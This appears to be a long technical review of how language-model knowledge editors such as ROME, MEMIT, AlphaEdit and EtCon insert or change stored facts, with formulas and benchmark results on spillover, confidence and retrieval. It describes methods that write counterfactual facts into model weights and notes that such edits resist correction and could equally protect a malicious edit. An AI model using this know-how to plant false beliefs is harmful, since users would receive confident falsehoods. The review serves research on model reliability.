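Finding the wanted value, v*, takes an optimization. With the weights fixed, the developer searches for a layer output that would make the model continue "The chief scientist of OpenAI is" with "Jakub Pachocki". The search minimizes

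average of −log P(new object) + KL divergence on "OpenAI is a"

The KL term penalizes any change in how the model completes "OpenAI is a", which helps preserve its general understanding of the company.

Finally, the developer changes the matrix:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W, W′ | The matrix before and after the edit |
| k* | The key for OpenAI |
| v* | The value that leads to "Jakub Pachocki" |
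| Wk* | The value the layer returns for OpenAI before the edit |
| C | The sum of kkᵀ over the keys k from a sample of Wikipedia text, a measure of how heavily the layer uses each direction |
| C⁻¹ | The inverse of C, which turns the update away from heavily used directions |
| ᵀ | Transpose, which turns a column of numbers into a row |

The difference v* − Wk* is the change the edit must make. Multiplying both sides by k* cancels the fraction and leaves W′k* = v*, so the layer returns exactly the value we want.

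### A worked case in two dimensions

The same formula shows what happens to every other fact. For another key k,

change in its value = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The fraction is the share of the intended change that spills over.

Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each, and W and C are both the identity matrix, which leaves any key unchanged. Let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). The layer currently returns (1, 0) for k*, so the intended change is (−1, 1). Another fact has the key (0.6, 0.8). The fraction is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the edit also moves this fact's value by 60% of the intended change, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). Kaplan and colleagues found the same kind of interference between similar names in fine-tuning.

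C can reduce the spillover. Suppose the Wikipedia sample often contains the other fact's key, so that C is the identity matrix plus 9kkᵀ. The fraction becomes 0.06 / 0.676, or about 9%, and the edited fact still gets its full change. C protects only the directions that the sample text uses.

### Editing thousands of facts

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with MEMIT, which changes the matrix by

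Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the keys of all the new facts side by side, and R holds the change each one needs. C₀ is the same Wikipedia measure, multiplied by a weight the developer can adjust. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME makes the layer return the new value exactly, while MEMIT uses a least-squares compromise. If C₀ were the identity matrix in the two-dimensional case, a MEMIT edit would move the target value only halfway and the other fact's value by 30%. A larger C₀ protects old facts better but weakens the new ones.

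MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, so that no single matrix has to change very much. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8. It makes one sixth of the required change in layer 3, recalculates what remains, makes one fifth of that in layer 4, and so on, until layer 8 supplies the rest.

When Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 real facts into GPT-J with MEMIT, accuracy on those facts reached 96.7%, and accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at about 27%. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row gave only 21.0% accuracy on the inserted facts and reduced accuracy on unrelated facts to 0.9%. MEMIT does less well when it inserts facts one at a time. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), the model's answers about neighboring facts got steadily worse with successive MEMIT edits, although it lost only about a third as many earlier edits as with ROME.

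Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to keep updates away from stored facts altogether. They took the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts, found the directions those keys hardly use, and built a matrix P that removes every other part of an update. The formula becomes

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method is also meant to preserve. The identity matrix I keeps the calculation stable. C₀ is no longer included because P now serves the same purpose.

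In the two-dimensional case, P would remove the direction (0.6, 0.8). If we ignore I, the edit could then reach its target without moving the other fact at all, though the change to the matrix would be 25% larger. But if the model also stored a third fact whose key pointed in another direction, the two stored keys would span the plane, leaving no direction free for an edit. A real layer has thousands of directions, but few are completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if its eigenvalue, a measure of how much the stored keys use it, is no more than 0.01, so even the facts in the sample are only approximately protected.

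### Learned editors and attached memories

MEND trains a second network to convert the gradient for a new fact, the direction in which ordinary training would move the weights, into a more targeted change. Its edits often change what the model says about other subjects too. When Meng and colleagues used it to insert the false statement that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, GPT-2 XL began to describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist. After 10,000 edits with MEND, GPT-J answered 19.4% of the questions about the new facts correctly, down from 26.4% before the edits.

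Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and add a memory. SERAC sends questions about edited facts through a separate set of weights. GRACE keeps a list of keys and values beside one layer and substitutes the stored value when a question matches a stored key. In-context editing uses the simplest memory, the prompt. It places the new fact before the question, as retrieval does, but without a search step.

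### The standard scores and what they miss

The most common test, CounterFact, uses counterfactual edits and reports three scores:

success = share of edits for which P(new object) > P(old object)

paraphrase = the same share for reworded prompts

locality = share of prompts about similar subjects for which P(true object) > P(new object)

For example, after an edit that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris, locality measures whether it still places other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. The table shows Fang and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits.

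| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit is clearly the best of the three editors, but locality still fell by more than 21 points. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores. When they continued editing, performance held steady through 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. The method's advantage did not carry over evenly to newer model families, and large numbers of edits harmed general abilities and refusal behavior on a safety test.

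High scores on this test can hide several problems. One is that an edited model may prefer the new answer but not write it. When Pohl and colleagues compared editing methods, MEMIT led on preference but not on written answers. They also used RippleEdits, which tests both the consequences of an edit and the facts it should leave alone. Unedited GPT-J scored 54.3% on written answers in that test, higher than after any of the four editing methods they tried, so every method lost more right answers than it gained.

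Like a fact learned from documents, an edit often works in one direction only, so the reverse question needs a second edit.

A successful edit can lead to new fabrications. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he "was known for inventing the first vaccine", a claim that was not part of the edit. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will still guess plausible facts with no basis in evidence. The standard scores do not track these guesses, the model's confidence or whether it abstains.

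### Facts the model really had wrong

Huang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B correctly answered between 37% and 61% of the questions in three common test sets before any editing. Their own test set, HalluEditBench, avoids this by using only questions that the model answers wrongly before editing, so every method starts from zero accuracy. They wrote the questions from entries in the database Wikidata on 26 topics, leaving out questions with more than one right answer. They then tested seven editing methods on about 2,000 questions for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

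The results were much worse than on the older sets. FT-M, a variant of fine-tuning, had scored almost 100% on those sets but corrected only about 60% of the errors in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. MEMIT's score fell similarly. GRACE and in-context editing, which don't change the weights, corrected the most errors.

Correcting the answer to the original question often did not improve answers to related ones. Only in-context editing clearly improved answers to reworded, reversed and multiple-choice questions. GRACE made those answers worse, which suggests that its memory responds more to a question's wording than to its meaning. Most editing methods did worse than no editing on questions about the consequences of an edit, such as the chief scientist's country of birth.

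HalluEditBench measures locality with other questions about the edited subject, such as who OpenAI's chief executive is. On Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, every method except FT-M and in-context editing left fewer than 40% of these answers unchanged. This test is harder than one about similar subjects because ROME and MEMIT calculate the key from the subject's name alone, so all facts about OpenAI share the key that the edit targets. The score also counts a change from one wrong answer to another as damage.

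Weight editing did better when a user disputed the corrected answer. Huang and colleagues told the models up to ten times that they were wrong. On Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, facts inserted with ROME or MEMIT held up almost unchanged, while the models abandoned those from GRACE and in-context editing more readily. This resistance is useful if the edit is true, but it would equally protect a malicious edit.

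### Theoretical and practical limits

In June 2026, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, proposed an explanation for the damage. A model's internal states vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the variation along the strongest direction was more than 100 million times that along the weakest. They measure the effect of an edit along each direction by

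relative change = |c| / (σ / √n)

Here c is the change the edit causes along that direction, σ is the direction's singular value, which measures total variation along it over n samples, and σ/√n is the state's usual size along it. A change of 0.01 is 0.1% of the usual size if that size is 10, but ten times the usual size if it is 0.001. If successive edits shift the state the same way, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits.

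This shows that a small edit can cause a large relative change, but not that the model relies on the faint directions where the change occurs. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis. For ROME and MEMIT, performance was generally worse when distortion was larger, but AlphaEdit showed no significant correlation. Distortion and errors would both tend to rise as edits accumulate, so even a strong correlation could not prove that one caused the other.

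The practical results are more persuasive. The edited models had to write their own answers, and a larger model graded those answers by meaning. The table gives scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model. SCR, included for comparison, searches stored text and adds the relevant parts to the prompt.

| Method | Taught fact, one edit | Taught facts, sequential editing | Rewordings, sequential editing | Consequences, sequential editing |
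|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4.4% |
| ROME | 36% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| MEND | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43% | 46% | 35% | 7.6% |
| GRACE | 31% | 38% | 3% | 4.0% |
| SCR | 85% | 90% | 90% | 45.3% |

ROME and MEND destroyed the model under sequential editing, but AlphaEdit did not. On the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit reached 69.5% on taught facts, but it rarely enabled a model to work out what followed from them. On the reasoning model, it roughly halved the locality score, from an already low 15.5% before editing to 8%.

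The effect on reasoning tests was similar. ROME lowered average accuracy by 2.7 points after 10 edits and reduced it to almost zero after 100. MEND reduced it to zero after 10 edits. AlphaEdit barely changed it after 100 edits.

In models that reason in writing before they answer, an edit could make the correct name the most likely next token, but the reasoning that followed sometimes went back to the outdated fact. In other cases, the model made up a plausible explanation to reconcile the new answer with everything else it had learned. These individual examples do not show how often edits lead to such fabrication.

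### Protecting mathematics and code

Kwon and colleagues accept that current editors destroy abilities, but they blame the text used to choose what to protect. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all use a sample of Wikipedia, which contains little mathematics or code, so the directions that a model needs for those tasks are largely unprotected. The usual locality score misses the damage because it covers only facts similar to the edited ones.

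They tested this idea on OLMo 2 7B, whose training data is public. Before editing, the model solved 77.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, it solved 35.2% with Wikipedia as the protected text and 48.5% with a sample of its pretraining data, which reduced the loss by about a third.

Few developers publish their training data, and post-training changes what a model does with it. Moir therefore uses text that the model itself generates as the protected text. It generates 100,000 passages of up to 256 tokens and calculates C from them, which takes about two hours. Each passage starts from one random token, and the resulting passages included code, mathematics, several languages and ordinary prose. Without the random token, more than half of the passages opened with the marker for an assistant's turn, and many read like replies to a user.

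The best result came from Qwen3 8B, which scored 88.2% on GSM8K before editing. After AlphaEdit inserted 20,000 facts at once, the model still scored 79.9% with Moir, compared with 10.9% with Wikipedia text. But the benefit depends heavily on the model. After the same number of edits, OLMo 2 scored 75.5% with Moir and 74.5% with Wikipedia, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.6% and 71.8%.

A good mathematics score also doesn't show that the model learned the new facts. The table gives both the mathematics score and the new-fact score for Qwen3 8B, again edited with AlphaEdit. The new-fact scoring is lenient because it gives partial credit for each correct token.

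| Edits | Protected text | New facts | Neighboring facts | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at once | Wikipedia | 62.0% | 59.1% | 2.6% |
| 10,000 at once | Moir | 47.4% | 61.9% | 75.9% |
| 5,000 one at a time | Wikipedia | 81.4% | 57.3% | 0.2% |
| 5,000 one at a time | Moir | 85.3% | 36.9% | 56.5% |

With 10,000 facts edited at once, Moir preserved the model's mathematical ability, but the model learned fewer of the facts. When the edits were made one at a time, the model learned slightly more of them, but the edits damaged many more neighboring facts. This would be expected if a layer has limited room, since protecting some directions pushes the edits into others. In all four cases, the model correctly answered at most about 27% of the questions about consequences.

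Moir is good evidence against the claim that thousands of edits must ruin a model's reasoning, at least for models with 7 or 8 billion weights. It does much less to address the finding that edited models seldom apply what they have learned.

### Why a new event is harder than a changed fact

Most editing data consists of swaps, in which the subject and relation are already represented in the model and the edit replaces one object with another. News often introduces a new subject with many facts attached. A new treaty between several countries, for example, has a name that was not in the training data, along with a date, a place, signatories, terms and perhaps a dispute over ratification.

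The model was not trained on the new treaty's name, so the treaty's key will probably resemble those of older treaties. In the two-dimensional case, that kind of overlap caused the spillover.

The linked facts cause a more basic difficulty because ROME and MEMIT calculate the key from the subject alone, so every fact about the treaty has the same key. If the developer gives MEMIT ten of these facts, each with a separately optimized value, the least-squares formula has to fit ten values to one key. The closest fit is roughly their average, which contains about a tenth of each intended change. Optimizing a single value for all ten facts would avoid the conflict, but that value would have to encode the whole event.

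The format also excludes some facts, because MEMIT does not accept two different objects for the same subject and relation, such as two signatories of one treaty. Edits also work in only one direction. A model that can list the treaty's terms may still fail to mention the treaty when asked about a country that signed it, so each country needs its own edits.

Ren and colleagues tested knowledge editing on events with ELKEN, a dataset that describes each event through several questions and answers. On three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, most methods that change the weights did poorly after a single event was edited in, and almost completely failed when events were edited in one after another. AlphaEdit, which had worked on long sequences of separate facts, did much worse on events. SCR, which only finds the relevant text and puts it in the prompt, gave the best results in nearly every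 setting.

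## What editing does to confidence and to facts left unedited

An edit can change a model's confidence as well as its answers, and the effect can differ between the edited fact and facts left unedited. If a developer edits a model to answer that Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, low confidence in that answer makes a correct update less useful. Misplaced confidence about another company's chief scientist is more dangerous, because the developer has no particular reason to check that answer.

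### Confidence in the edited fact

In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) measured the confidence of ten models before and after editing. The models had 3 to 8 billion weights; five were pretrained, and the other five were their post-trained versions. The editing methods were ROME, MEND and IKE (a form of in-context editing). The edits were counterfactual, such as changing Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria. The researchers asked each question in its original wording and as a paraphrase, and used the probability of the whole answer as the model's confidence.

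The table shows some of the results for ROME on paraphrased questions. Before editing, the true answer counts as correct, and afterward the edited one does. Each confidence figure is the sum of the accuracy and the signed error (average confidence minus accuracy) that the study reports.

| Model | Accuracy before | Confidence before | Accuracy after | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, pretrained | 18% | 15% | 53% | 43% |
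| Llama 2 7B, post-trained | 22% | 32% | 40% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B, pretrained | 25% | 13% | 69% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 21% | 24% | 64% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 18% | 16% | 38% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 21% | 26% | 44% | 43% |

Accuracy rose more than confidence in all ten models with ROME and in nine with IKE, so the signed error fell. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that an edit counts as a success once the new answer is clearly more probable than the alternatives, so nothing pushes its probability up to match the accuracy. MEND, which often failed to insert the fact, usually had the opposite effect. After MEND edits, the post-trained Llama 3 8B answered 33% of the paraphrased questions correctly, and its average confidence was 19 points too high.

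Preference training, the part of post-training that uses human judgments of responses, raises a model's confidence, which partly offsets the underconfidence caused by editing. After ROME edits, each post-trained model had a higher signed error than its pretrained version, and most were closer to zero. If a model is still underconfident, a help desk that forwards its uncertain answers to a person would forward many correct ones.

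These results do not show that edited models fabricate less. The test counts the taught answer "Syria" as correct, although it is false. By real-world facts, 69% of the pretrained Llama 3 8B's answers after editing were specific false statements, and its average confidence had risen from 13% to 55%. In a real update the new answers would be true, but the test would still cover only the facts the model was taught. A model that is underconfident about the new prime minister could still be overconfident about recent events that the developer left out.

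### Edits that depend on how the question is put

A model may also give the new answer a high probability without having learned the fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that editing encourages shortcuts that link a name to an answer regardless of what the sentence means. For example, after an edit that changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's native language from French to English, a model may also complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an image makes a classifier give the wrong label.

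This is plausible because these methods make their change at the last token of the subject, here "Darrieux". A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at that token is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The edit therefore promotes "English" in both sentences, and the model can take account of "not" only when it processes later tokens.

Liu and colleagues tested nine methods of this type on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. They also reversed the test by training on "is not English" and then asking what the language is. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the edited answer after being edited with AlphaEdit. Only the figures in the first column of results should be high.

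| Dataset | Edited with "is", asked "is" | Edited with "is", asked "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 83.0% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 73.2% |
| WikiData counterfactuals | 65.4% | 4.2% | 36.2% |

The paper describes this as a complete collapse on all four datasets, but on one of them, WikiData, Llama 3 gave the edited answer to only 4% to 8% of negated questions across the nine editing methods. Unedited language models also often mishandle "not", so some of the errors on the other datasets may not come from the edits.

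A true/false test avoids that problem. The researchers asked the edited models whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Qwen2.5 7B gave the new answer 93.4% of the time but judged only 37.3% of the new statements true. All nine methods scored between 27% and 37%, so the models usually rejected the facts they had been edited to state. Random guessing would have scored 50%.

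Such a model would look sure of the new fact if its confidence were measured by the probability it gives the answer, but doubtful if it were asked whether the answer is true. A developer should therefore use both measures after an edit.

#### Adding an "uncertain" option

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, gave edited models the option to express doubt. They inserted 1,000 facts into Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit and two newer editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit, then had the model choose between its old answer, the edited answer and "I am uncertain / not sure".

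When the model had to write its own answer, it gave the exact new answer for 78.0% of the facts after editing with AlphaEdit, 72.5% with RLEdit and 58.5% with UltraEdit. When given the three options, the AlphaEdit model still usually chose the new answer, but the RLEdit and UltraEdit models chose it less often than the unedited model did and chose "uncertain" much more often. Gu, Huang and colleagues call this mismatch between written and chosen answers "surface compliance".

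The additional "uncertain" answers were needless abstentions, because the developer had just taught the model those facts. The test did not cover untaught facts. It also supplied both possible answers, so the model had no opportunity to invent a third.

The researchers then added short passages to the prompt. The table shows how often each model chose the new answer.

| Passage in the prompt | Unedited | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
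|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 79.4% | 41.9% | 37.3% |
| Supports the old answer | 14.0% | 5.9% | 15.9% | 14.5% |
| Supports the new answer | 88.5% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Irrelevant | 17.6% | 69.4% | 21.9% | 20.0% |
| Supports a third answer | 31.5% | 53.6% | 36.6% | 30.1% |

In these figures, the RLEdit and UltraEdit models chose the new answer slightly more often than the unedited model when there was no passage, so it is safer to conclude that those edits barely changed the model's choice than that they made it worse. A passage supporting the old answer cut the AlphaEdit model's share of new answers from 79.4% to 5.9%, below the unedited model's 14.0%. Outdated articles stay on the web long after someone new takes office, so a search that finds one could undo an edit that otherwise works well.

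Some facts need updating more than once. Gu, Huang and colleagues replaced the 1,000 new answers with different ones and then restored the first set. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the first set 79.4% of the time after the first edit and 56.8% after the restoration. The share fell from 41.9% to 27.8% with RLEdit and from 37.3% to 34.2% with UltraEdit. An edited fact may therefore be harder to update again than one the model learned in pretraining.

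### Related answers after a single edit

Even one edit can disturb a model's knowledge of a related fact without affecting the standard scores. In *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited a model to answer "yes" when asked whether the basketball player Klay Thompson had ever changed teams. Before the edit, the model correctly described the Golden State Warriors as the only team Thompson's teammate Stephen Curry had played for. Afterward, it credited Curry with winning a championship for the Toronto Raptors in 2019. Curry never played for Toronto, which beat the Warriors for the title that year.

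The edit still received perfect scores for success and locality, because those scores typically check only the first token of an answer. Both answers about Curry began with "The Golden State Warriors", and the false claim came later. Checking only the first token can also make a failed edit look successful. After a MEMIT edit meant to make David Cameron the current prime minister, a model's answer began with his name but then gave his term as 2010 to 2016.

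To explain the interference, Gu, Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on how much an edit can change the edited layer's output for a fact it was meant to leave alone:

unintended change ≤ size of the edit × overlap with the directions it uses

An unedited fact's key nearly always overlaps to some degree with the directions along which the edit acts, because independent keys in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost never exactly perpendicular. This overlap gives only an upper limit on how large the change could be, so it doesn't show that the model's answer will change.

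The researchers also tried to reduce the overlap by adding a penalty to ROME for disturbing five chosen subjects. ROME normally takes about 25 optimization steps, but with a strong enough penalty it had not reached its target after 1,000. Protecting even a few facts can therefore interfere with an edit, although a different way of protecting them might interfere less.

#### Measuring the rise in uncertainty

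To detect such damage, Gu, Zhang and colleagues asked each question in six wordings and sampled five answers to each. A second model turned the answers into vectors that represent their meaning. The uncertainty U is the average of two distances, one between repeated answers to the same wording and the other between the typical answers to different wordings. The result is the relative growth:

growth = (U after editing − U before) / U before

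Uncertainty rose after editing in every case. With ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, it rose by 12% to 86% across three models and three datasets. For Llama 3 8B, it rose by 49% to 58% on facts added to Wikidata after July 2022, the set closest to a real update.

These figures are weaker evidence about neighboring facts than the Curry example suggests. Many of the questions were rewordings of the edited question, and others were about the same subject. IKE, which only adds text to the prompt, raised uncertainty by 79% on the recent facts, so damage to the weights cannot explain the whole effect. The Llama 3 tests also included an instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure. If an edit made the model abstain on some wordings and answer others, the measured uncertainty would rise even if the model invented nothing.

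In a smaller test, human judges rated answers to 20 edited questions and to related ones on a scale from 0 to 5. Ratings fell after editing with all three methods. For one group of related questions, the average fell from 3.60 to 2.90 with AlphaEdit and from 3.70 to 2.75 with MEMIT. However, even before any editing, the ratings for the 20 questions ranged from 3.05 to 3.90 depending on the method. Unless the models or questions differed, that is a lot of noise compared with the effect of the edits. The ratings support the claim that a single edit can harm related answers, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

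### Choosing between memory and a document

When a retrieved document contradicts a fact stored in a model, the model's answer can follow either one. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tested whether 1,000 edits affect which one the answer follows for unedited facts.

For each fact, the test compares the answer the unedited model remembered with an alternative asserted by a passage:

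log odds = log P(alternative) − log P(remembered answer)

Suppose a model's weights store the fact that a museum is in Lyon, but a passage in its prompt places the museum in Turin. If the model then gives Turin a probability of 0.6 and Lyon 0.2, the log odds in favor of the passage are log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. The further the log odds are from zero, the more confident the choice.

Each fact came with four kinds of passage. One supported the remembered answer, and the other three asserted the same alternative: one as a genuine update, one as a false claim stated plainly, and one as a false claim with unsupported appeals to authority. These three differed only in framing, so the test measures how a model responds to a claim's presentation, not whether it can check the claim.

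The main experiments used Qwen2.5 7B, with Mistral 7B for comparison. The edits came from CounterFact, and none of the test questions shared a subject with them. Anand kept only the questions that the unedited model answered confidently and correctly with three different prompts, which left 174 of 500 for Qwen. The editing methods were MEMIT, AlphaEdit and LoRA fine-tuning on one fact at a time, with either gentle or aggressive settings.

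The table gives results for Qwen after 1,000 edits. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Lower perplexity is better. The spread is the standard deviation of the log odds for plain false claims, relative to the unedited model. The last column shows the increase in the area under the risk-coverage curve. This area rises when confidence becomes worse at separating right choices from wrong ones.

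| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread | Increase in area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random noise as large as an edit | 62.50% | 9.9 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 62.75% | 29.0 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.5 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 61.00% | 39.2 | 0.46 | 0.124 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 30.7 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

With gentle LoRA, the MMLU score did not change, but the model's confidence became a much poorer guide to whether its choice was correct. Among the most confident quarter of choices, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%, about three times as much as the overall error rate did. Anand does not say which editor produced these error rates. A system that abstains only when the model is unsure would let most of these confident errors through.

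Gentle LoRA made the model stick to its remembered answers more, while MEMIT made it follow the passages more, yet both increased the area by about 0.10. A simple shift toward trusting or distrusting documents therefore does not explain the loss. The area depends only on the order of the log odds, so shrinking them all equally would not have changed it. The edits must therefore have changed which choices the model was most sure of.

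#### Controls

To test whether the effect comes simply from damaging the model, Anand added random noise to the same layers at five strengths. The strongest noise reduced the MMLU score to 37.25% but increased the area by only 0.088, less than MEMIT did with an MMLU score of 60.50%. In another comparison, noise that left the model with a slightly lower MMLU score than MEMIT did reduced the spread far less than MEMIT. An evaluation with no edit reproduced the original results exactly, so the testing procedure did not create the effect.

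The unchanged MMLU score is weaker evidence of an undamaged model than it appears. All the scores are multiples of 0.25 percentage points, which suggests a sample of 400 questions. The model would then have answered 251 questions correctly each time it scored 62.75%, but not necessarily the same ones. Gentle LoRA also nearly tripled the model's perplexity. But the strongest noise raised perplexity almost as much and harmed the choices less, so general damage probably does not explain the whole effect.

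Another control trained the model on mismatched facts, pairing each question with the answer to a different question. After 100 edits, this reduced the spread about as much as aggressive LoRA did with the intended facts. Anand therefore attributes the aggressive LoRA result to fine-tuning in general and excludes it from the main claim. After 1,000 edits the mismatched facts ruined the model, so this control could not show whether the other editors' results were also due to fine-tuning in general. The distinction matters little to a developer, because the update causes the harm either way.

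The effect also appeared with reworded questions, with the ZsRE dataset, and with test questions that shared neither a subject nor a type of fact with the edits. On Mistral 7B, gentle LoRA increased the area by 0.047, 0.090 or 0.149, depending on the order of the same 1,000 edits. These results are good evidence that the effect occurs in a second model, but not of its size.

MEMIT changed five layers of Qwen. Changing only one of these layers had almost no effect on the spread, and leaving any one unchanged removed only about half the effect, so a developer who inspected the layers separately would have missed the problem.

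#### Results with retrieval

Anand tested the models in a complete retrieval system, using a collection of one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading document for each question, plus 600 irrelevant ones. The search step ran once, so every version of the model received the same three documents. Accuracy on open questions fell from 59.2% before editing to 47.1% with gentle LoRA and 45.4% with MEMIT. The edited models followed a misleading document on most questions.

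This was a stress test, because every question came with all three competing documents. An ordinary search would usually return fewer conflicting documents, so the loss might be smaller. The log-odds test ranked five versions of the model in the same order as their accuracy with retrieval, but it was less useful for individual facts. It predicted which answers would fail after gentle LoRA (0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), but did no better than chance after MEMIT (0.51).

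The unedited facts in this experiment were ones the model had already learned well, unlike untaught facts, for which it has no stored answer to compare with a document. The experiment shows that editing can disrupt a model's confidence well beyond the edited facts, but it doesn't measure how often the model would make up an answer about a recent event.

#### Settings that ruined the model

Three of the five model-editor combinations that Anand reports scored near 25% on MMLU after editing, the score expected from guessing. These were AlphaEdit on Qwen (27.50%), MEMIT on Mistral (24.25%) and aggressive LoRA on Mistral (21.25%). The settings came from the published software. The edited facts still scored 100% for success, and locality looked normal.

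AlphaEdit's result depended heavily on the order of the edits. Two orders reduced Qwen to about chance, while a third left it at 51.75%. Qwen scored 57.50% with batches of 200 edits and 22.75% with batches of 50. Suresh and Hariharan had found AlphaEdit steady through 3,000 edits, so the collapse is not inevitable. Anand also used a sample of 20,000 instead of 100,000 to estimate which directions to protect, which may have weakened the method. Even so, these cases show that a developer should run a general test after a series of edits and not rely on the editing scores.

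### Proposed remedies

*EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the gap between storing a fact and using it in a written answer. The model is first fine-tuned on examples that contain its own written reasoning, with the final answer replaced by the new one. This fine-tuning changes only selected feed-forward layers and stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by a set proportion. Reinforcement learning then rewards complete answers that give the new fact, follow the required format, add nothing extraneous and do not contradict themselves.

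The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after 1,000 edits made one at a time. The model wrote its own answers, and GPT-4.1 graded them. "Consolidation" means adding only the reinforcement-learning stage to another method.

| Method | Taught facts | Rewordings | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.8% | 2.4% | 38.6% |
| FT-M | 16.6% | 15.5% | 29.3% |
| FT-M with consolidation | 62.9% | 52.7% | 24.9% |
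| AlphaEdit | 18.7% | 14.0% | 6.3% |
| AlphaEdit with consolidation | 50.4% | 38.7% | 5.4% |
| EtCon | 73.5% | 63.1% | 30.2% |

Consolidation greatly improved the written answers, but it did not repair damage to unrelated facts. AlphaEdit had reduced Qwen2.5 7B's score on another dataset to 0%, and the score was still 0% after consolidation. EtCon's score on taught facts fell from 73.5% after 1,000 edits to 58.2% after 3,000.

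The choice of rewards made a large difference. Without the reward for avoiding extra content, the model sometimes gave both the old and new facts, which increased its chance of being right. It often gave the new answer and then immediately reverted to the old one when the reward for consistency was removed.

EtCon's results give only indirect evidence of how it affects abstention. SQuAD 2.0 is a reading test in which about half the questions have no answer in the passage. Qwen2.5 7B matched the expected response exactly on 9.9% of the questions both before editing and after EtCon. The model that collapsed after editing with AlphaEdit scored 50.1%, probably because it gave no usable answers and was therefore marked correct on all the unanswerable questions. EtCon's reward never favors "I don't know". Kang and colleagues' results suggest that training on specific answers to unfamiliar questions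 encourages guessing, so EtCon needs to be tested on facts the model wasn't taught before anyone treats it as a remedy for fabrication.

*One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to edit a model's confidence directly. Ordinary editing raises the probability of one answer, even when several are reasonable. The paper's method, SoftEdit, takes a list of answers with a target probability for each, such as the share of people who gave it. It learns a small change to the model's final layer and stores it separately. When a new question is close enough in meaning to the edited one, SoftEdit applies the change temporarily, so the original weights stay intact.

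The researchers tested SoftEdit on three language models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using commonsense questions that people had answered in different ways. They scored how closely each model's probabilities matched the target, from 0 to 1. Editing raised the score from 0.04 or less to between 0.93 and 0.95, and the score on reworded questions reached 0.70 to 0.73. On similar questions with different target probabilities, the score was only 0.47 to 0.52, though still better than with any other editor they tested.

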